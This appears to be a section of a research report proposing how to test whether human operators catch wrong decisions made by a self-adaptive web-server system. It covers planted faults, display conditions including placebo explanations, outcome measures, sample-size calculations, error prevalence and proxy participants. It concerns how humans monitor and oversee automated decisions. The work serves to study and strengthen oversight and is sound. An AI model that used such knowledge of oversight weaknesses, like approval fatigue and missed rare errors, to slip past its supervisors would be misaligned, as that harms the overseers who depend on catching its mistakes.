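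Errors are also far more common in the laboratory. The AI was wrong in 16 to 35 per cent of cases in the experiments on reviews, test questions, meals, mazes and loans. Suppose a missed error does 100 units of harm and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. If one decision in five is wrong, a check prevents 16 units of harm on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, it prevents 0.8, and an operator has no reason to check if the effort of a check is equivalent to one unit of harm. The share of wrong decisions that people accept should therefore rise as errors become rarer, although the total number of accepted errors may well fall.

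Accepting a decision without checking it is sometimes sensible. Fok and Weld argue that researchers should judge reliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better, not by how one case turned out. An operator who lets through a decision from a system with an excellent record may have followed the best available policy. But if a rare error could take down the whole site, the loss L in the inequality is so large that checking is worthwhile even when the error probability p is tiny. An adaptive system could therefore direct operators' attention to decisions with serious consequences instead of spreading it equally across all decisions.

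In most of these experiments, advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but for an operator on the loop, being distracted has the same effect as accepting the system's action. This makes overreliance more likely and underreliance less likely. An explanation also can't help an operator who never looks at it, whereas experimenters put explanations directly in front of participants.

The same difference makes it harder to have people commit to an answer first, because the system would have to announce each decision and wait for their response. A 30-second wait, like the one in the meals experiment, is half the time a new server takes to boot. It might be more practical for operators to record their expectations in advance, such as eight to twelve servers for the evening, and for the system to alert them when it goes outside that range. These experiments did not test this.

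Expertise should reduce overreliance. Someone who knows the website's normal traffic can check a decision faster and is more likely to find the mistake, which lowers C and raises q. Professional responsibility also raises the stakes, and the maze participants accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. Vaccaro and colleagues found a benefit where people were better than the AI, which also suggests that expertise helps, provided that operators are better at some of the decisions. They may well know more about tomorrow's sale but be worse at estimating how long a queue of requests will take to clear.

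There is little direct evidence on experts, however. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of participant type on performance, while the 2026 update found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other people did. Neither result is about accepting wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues point out that experts also rely on mental shortcuts, and the airline pilots who checked a transparent planner less often show that training doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Expertise probably protects operators much better against errors that conflict with what they already know than against a faulty reading that looks normal.

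## How to design a test of oversight

A direct test of oversight would have operators supervise a running self-adaptive system that makes some wrong decisions, and count how many they stop. SWIM suits this because a bad decision harms no real website and every operator can face the same traffic. Operators would work on the loop and could veto an adaptation or replace it with a better one. To judge decisions, they would also need a written brief with the day's priorities, for example that revenue counts double until evening because of a sale.

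### Placing the errors

Researchers already plant faults to test adaptation software. In *mRUBiS* (2018), a simulator injects problems into a system, the adaptation software tries to fix them, and the simulator checks whether any remain. A test of oversight needs the faults in the managing system instead, so that finding them is the operator's job. Three kinds would cover most of the difficulties that earlier experiments raise:

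- **A wrong reward weighting.** The managing system gives revenue half the weight that the brief does, so it drops the optional content in the middle of the sale.
- **A faulty sensor.** The response-time reading sticks at 0.3 seconds while pages really take two, so the system removes servers that it needs.
- **An outdated model.** The system's estimate of how much traffic one server can handle dates from before an update that made pages heavier. Its readings are correct, but its forecasts are too optimistic.

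An explanation should help operators catch the wrong weighting. If it states that user satisfaction currently matters more than revenue, an attentive operator will notice that this contradicts the brief. With the stuck sensor or the outdated model, the explanation would repeat the system's mistake, for example "Pages load in 0.3 seconds, so two servers can be removed". A study that planted only weighting errors would therefore make explanations look better than they are, so researchers should report the results for each kind of error separately.

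Operators must also be able to catch every error. A count of timed-out requests would expose the stuck sensor, and a record of past forecasts beside what happened would expose the old model. All operators should have both, whatever else is on their screens.

The errors should vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was two points off and 55 per cent when it was four points off. If all the errors are glaring, or all nearly invisible, every group will score about the same and the study will find no effect. The errors should also vary in form. For example, a sensor could stick in one episode and drift slowly in another. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that people who repeatedly meet the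 same few failures become practised at handling them.

Researchers also need to know which of the unplanted decisions were wrong. In live operation this is often a matter of opinion, but SWIM can quickly replay the same moment with a different choice. One replay isn't enough, because adding a server may have been sensible even if the expected surge never came. It is fairer to run each option against a few hundred plausible continuations of the traffic, and call the adaptation wrong if its average result is clearly worse than that of the best alternative.

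### Four groups

Researchers would assign operators at random to one of four displays:

- **Data:** ordinary monitoring data and a list of the system's actions.
- **Explanation:** the same data, with the system's reason for each adaptation.
- **Placebo:** the same data, with an empty reason, such as "The system removed two servers because its analysis favoured fewer servers."
- **Judge first:** the same data without reasons, but operators state what they would do before they see what the system has decided.

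The data group is the control that the 2023 study of XRL-DINE lacked. Comparing it with the explanation group measures the effect of adding explanations, but not how much of that effect comes from their content. People may be more inclined to accept a decision just because it comes with a reason.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which 30 people used a mock nutrition app. They chose meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as that the app needed her details because they were necessary for the algorithm. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four out of ten people did in each of the other two.

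In the questionnaire, nine of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with two of the ten given no explanations. Eight of the ten given empty explanations felt that they understood how the algorithm processed the data, although they had learned nothing about it, compared with six of the ten given real explanations. The groups were small, and a difference of four to none would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Still, Eiband and colleagues make a good case for using empty explanations as a baseline.

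A placebo explanation could lower acceptance as well as raise it. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) had people guess whether songs had won the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The effect of a placebo may also wear off. Participants in the nutrition study used the app for a few minutes, while an operator who reads 200 empty reasons will probably notice that they are empty. Researchers should analyze the first and last parts of the session separately.

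Asking operators in the judge-first group for their own judgement also alerts them that a decision is coming, so they look at the screen. To remove this unfair advantage, researchers should give the other three groups the same alert at the same moment. The time operators spend answering should count as a disadvantage of the judge-first display.

### What to record

The main outcomes are the share of wrong adaptations that operators stop and the share of correct ones that they veto. Researchers should count what operators do, not what they say they noticed. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and only 10 per cent of the AI's correct ratings, so they could often tell the difference. But they revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of the cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17 per cent of cases in which the AI's rating was correct.

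A test should measure how long operators take to act separately from how often they catch errors. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students supervise simulated air traffic. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself, and for the rest it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict. The two groups caught the automation's failures about equally often, but students with the more powerful automation took 12 seconds longer to do so. In SWIM, that is a fifth of the time a new server takes to start. The analysis should include errors that nobody stopped, recorded as cases where time ran out. Otherwise a group that catches only the easy errors will look fast.

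Speed can also improve without any gain in accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

The quality of the remedy is harder to score, because several actions may work. An operator could answer a wrongly removed server by putting it back or by lowering the dimmer. SWIM allows a score based on results:

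remedy score = (result of the operator's action − result if the adaptation stands) / (result of the best action − result if the adaptation stands)

If letting the adaptation stand yields 40 points of utility, the best action yields 100 and the operator's action yields 85, the score is (85 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.75. A negative score means the operator made things worse.

The last main outcome is utility over the whole session. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* gives formulas for revenue and cost in SWIM, and researchers can read the rate of timed-out requests directly from the simulation. They can also run the same traffic with no operator, which takes almost no extra work. If every group does worse than the unsupervised system, the operators' needless vetoes lost more utility than their catches saved. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as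 people and system together doing better than either alone, and this comparison tests whether they do better than the system alone.

Measuring utility creates a practical problem because each veto changes what happens next. After ten minutes, two operators may be supervising quite different websites with different errors. One solution is to test judgement in short episodes that start from a fixed state, then measure utility in a continuous run at the end.

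Researchers should also record trust, but as a secondary measure, because it doesn't predict intervention in a consistent direction. Griffiths and colleagues found that people were more likely to catch a failure when they trusted the automation more than they usually did. In an earlier experiment by the same group, higher trust was associated with slower responses.

### How many people

Suppose that operators with ordinary data stop 60 per cent of wrong adaptations, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 75 per cent. They accept the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of wrong adaptations in each group is

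n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p is their average, 0.675. The top line comes to about 3.41 and the bottom line to 0.0225, so n is about 152.

This number assumes that the 152 judgements are independent, as if each came from a different person. Ten judgements by one careful operator tell us less than that, because a person who catches one error is more likely to catch the next. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

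design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of wrong adaptations per person and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same person. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. Each group then needs about 426 wrong adaptations, or 43 people, so the four groups need 172 people in total.

The length of each person's session depends on how often the system is wrong. If 5 per cent of adaptations are wrong, the trade-off looks like this:

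| Wrong adaptations per person | People per group | Adaptations each person must see |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 40 |
| 5 | 55 | 100 |
| 10 | 43 | 200 |
| 20 | 37 | 400 |
| 40 | 34 | 800 |

Lengthening sessions soon does little to reduce the number of people needed. Each group needs at least 31 people, however many errors each person is given, because longer sessions don't reduce the differences between people. Using five errors per person instead of ten halves each session and adds only 12 people per group, so it is probably the better choice unless operators are very hard to find.

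The number of people needed also depends on the guess for ρ. In Griffiths and colleagues' data, about 37 per cent of the variation in catching failures lay between people, but this figure comes from a logistic model, which puts the correlation on a different scale. A rough conversion gives a ρ of about 0.24, which would raise the requirement from 43 people per group to 49. Using 0.37 without converting it would overstate the requirement, at 66. A pilot study would give a better estimate of ρ.

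Forty-three people per group is enough for one main comparison, which the researchers should choose in advance. Comparing each of the other three displays with the data group, and correcting for the added risk of false positives, takes about 57 per group. Detecting a rise half as large, from 60 to 67.5 per cent, takes about 180 per group. If the ten errors are split evenly among the three kinds, the study can detect only rises of about 19 points or more for any one kind, so it could easily miss a moderate harm from explanations that repeat a sensor fault.

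### How often the system should be wrong

Frequent errors keep the study short but make operators unrealistically alert. SWIM's standard traffic recording lasts an hour and 45 minutes in real time, so at about one adaptation a minute, 200 adaptations would fill two runs. At that pace, ten errors would take 20 minutes to occur if half the adaptations were wrong, but almost 17 hours if one in a hundred were. The lower error rate is closer to that of a system anyone would deploy.

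The best evidence that prevalence matters comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal caseload over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1 per cent of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed only 12 per cent. The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

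A study in which half the adaptations are wrong could greatly overstate how many errors operators would stop at work, because frequent errors may keep people alert. The comparison between displays might not hold at work either, even if every group in the study is equally alert. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which reliable systems made people complacent, particularly when the system didn't explain its behaviour, so explanations might help more when errors are rare. But in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, when the software was right 90 per cent of the time, people rejected 65 per cent of its wrong advice with the more transparent display and 67 per cent with the less transparent one.

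Planted errors can also train people to find them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared on only 10 per cent of screens. They missed fewer when the researchers mixed in extra screens that contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. When there were two possible targets, the benefit went mainly to the one that appeared more often in the extra screens. Operators who have met four stuck sensors may therefore get better at noticing stuck sensors but not hostile traffic. Withholding feedback until the end should reduce this effect, though it probably won't remove it.

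Another option is to give each person a single error. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), people in a flight simulation were worse at noticing one failure of the automation than at noticing engine faults under manual control. They were more likely to notice the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. One late error per person is therefore a realistic test, and it keeps the judgements fully independent, but this design needs 152 people per group, or 608 in all.

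A sensible compromise would be to run the main study with 5 per cent of adaptations wrong and a smaller one with 20 per cent. Cheaper studies with frequent errors become more credible if the difference between displays is about the same in both, but not if it shrinks or reverses when errors are rarer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. This may take weeks to develop, so even the main study, which lasts only an afternoon, could miss it.

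To study longer periods, companies could copy the mammogram method and occasionally place a wrong adaptation in an operator's normal work. Becker and colleagues describe a similar practice at airports, where many countries require software that projects pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screeners who spot one that it was a test. On a live website, a safeguard would have to cancel the planted adaptation just before it took effect.

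### Who can stand in for an operator

Professional operators are scarce and expensive, so most studies use proxy participants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has examined the limits of this approach. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 1*, trained university students to act as reactor operators at simplified control panels. The students checked readings, watched for changes and carried out instructions. The researchers left out tasks that require knowing how a plant works, because the students lacked that knowledge. They then ran a fourth experiment with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator, to check the earlier findings on people who had it.

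The same division works for SWIM. A student with a brief and an hour of training can see that a stated reason contradicts the day's priorities, so proxies should be good enough for weighting errors. Students can also learn to compare the response-time reading with the number of timeouts, but the study then measures whether they follow a rule they were just taught, while a real operator would have to think of the check. The outdated model is the hardest case because noticing it depends on a sense of what ten servers normally handle. For that, researchers need people who have run websites. Engineers who used to do so are a reasonable substitute for current operators, much like the formerly licensed reactor operators.

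Hughes and colleagues mainly studied workload, so their experiments can't show that students catch wrong decisions the way professionals do. An easy check is to have a few professionals take the student version of the test. The professionals will probably catch more errors overall, which doesn't matter much. But if explanations help students and slow professionals down, the student results shouldn't guide the design.

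When only a few professionals are available, each can use more than one display. If the benefit is the same for everyone, comparing each person's results across displays removes the effect of differences between people. With ten wrong adaptations under each display and ρ at 0.2, 13 people could then replace the 86 in two separate groups. Real benefits vary, so 20 would be safer. The larger problem is that an operator who learns from the explanations that the system undervalues revenue will still know this when the explanations are gone. Using a differently configured system with each display helps, as does varying the order of the displays.

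Several teams could also pool their results, as the Western Australian researchers did with six of their own experiments. Four teams with 11 people per group would reach the required 43 or so per group. They would have to agree beforehand on the errors, the brief and the outcomes, which is easier than usual because anyone can download SWIM and run the same traffic.

Watkins, Grasso and colleagues note in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that professional operators can reach a good outcome by many paths, which makes controlled comparison difficult. To address this, the Commission's researchers had a team member play the senior operator and keep the scenario on course. In SWIM, the fixed episodes and the remedy score serve the same purpose.

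### Whether a prototype justifies the cost

People who build research prototypes may object that this test is far too much for a tool that could be obsolete in a year, and the objection is fair for a doctoral student with a new way to draw reward charts. With 40 minutes of training and 200 adaptations, each of 172 students would need about four hours. Paying them the A$15 an hour that Gegoff and colleagues paid, plus their maximum bonus of A$18 each, would cost about A$13,400. Preparing the errors and supervising the sessions would cost much more, and professional engineers would cost several times as much as students.

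A team that cannot run the full test can run a smaller one. Dropping the placebo and judge-first groups halves the number of people needed, but the test then cannot show why an explanation worked. A comprehension test with 20 people can reveal a chart that nobody can read, and a computed check can reveal explanations that misdescribe the decision. Researchers can also use software in place of people to debug the materials. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used an AI model to review financial drafts with planted errors. The model caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one and all of them with nine. A run like that can confirm that the planted errors are findable, but according to the paper, its results are not direct evidence about people.

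These cheaper studies are useful for rejecting designs. An explanation that misleads readers in a quiet room is unlikely to help them during a traffic surge, so the team can drop it without a large trial. Passing them is weaker evidence that a design works. After a good result on a comprehension test, a team can report that people understood the display, but to report that it improves oversight, the team needs to have let the system make mistakes and counted how many of those mistakes people stopped.
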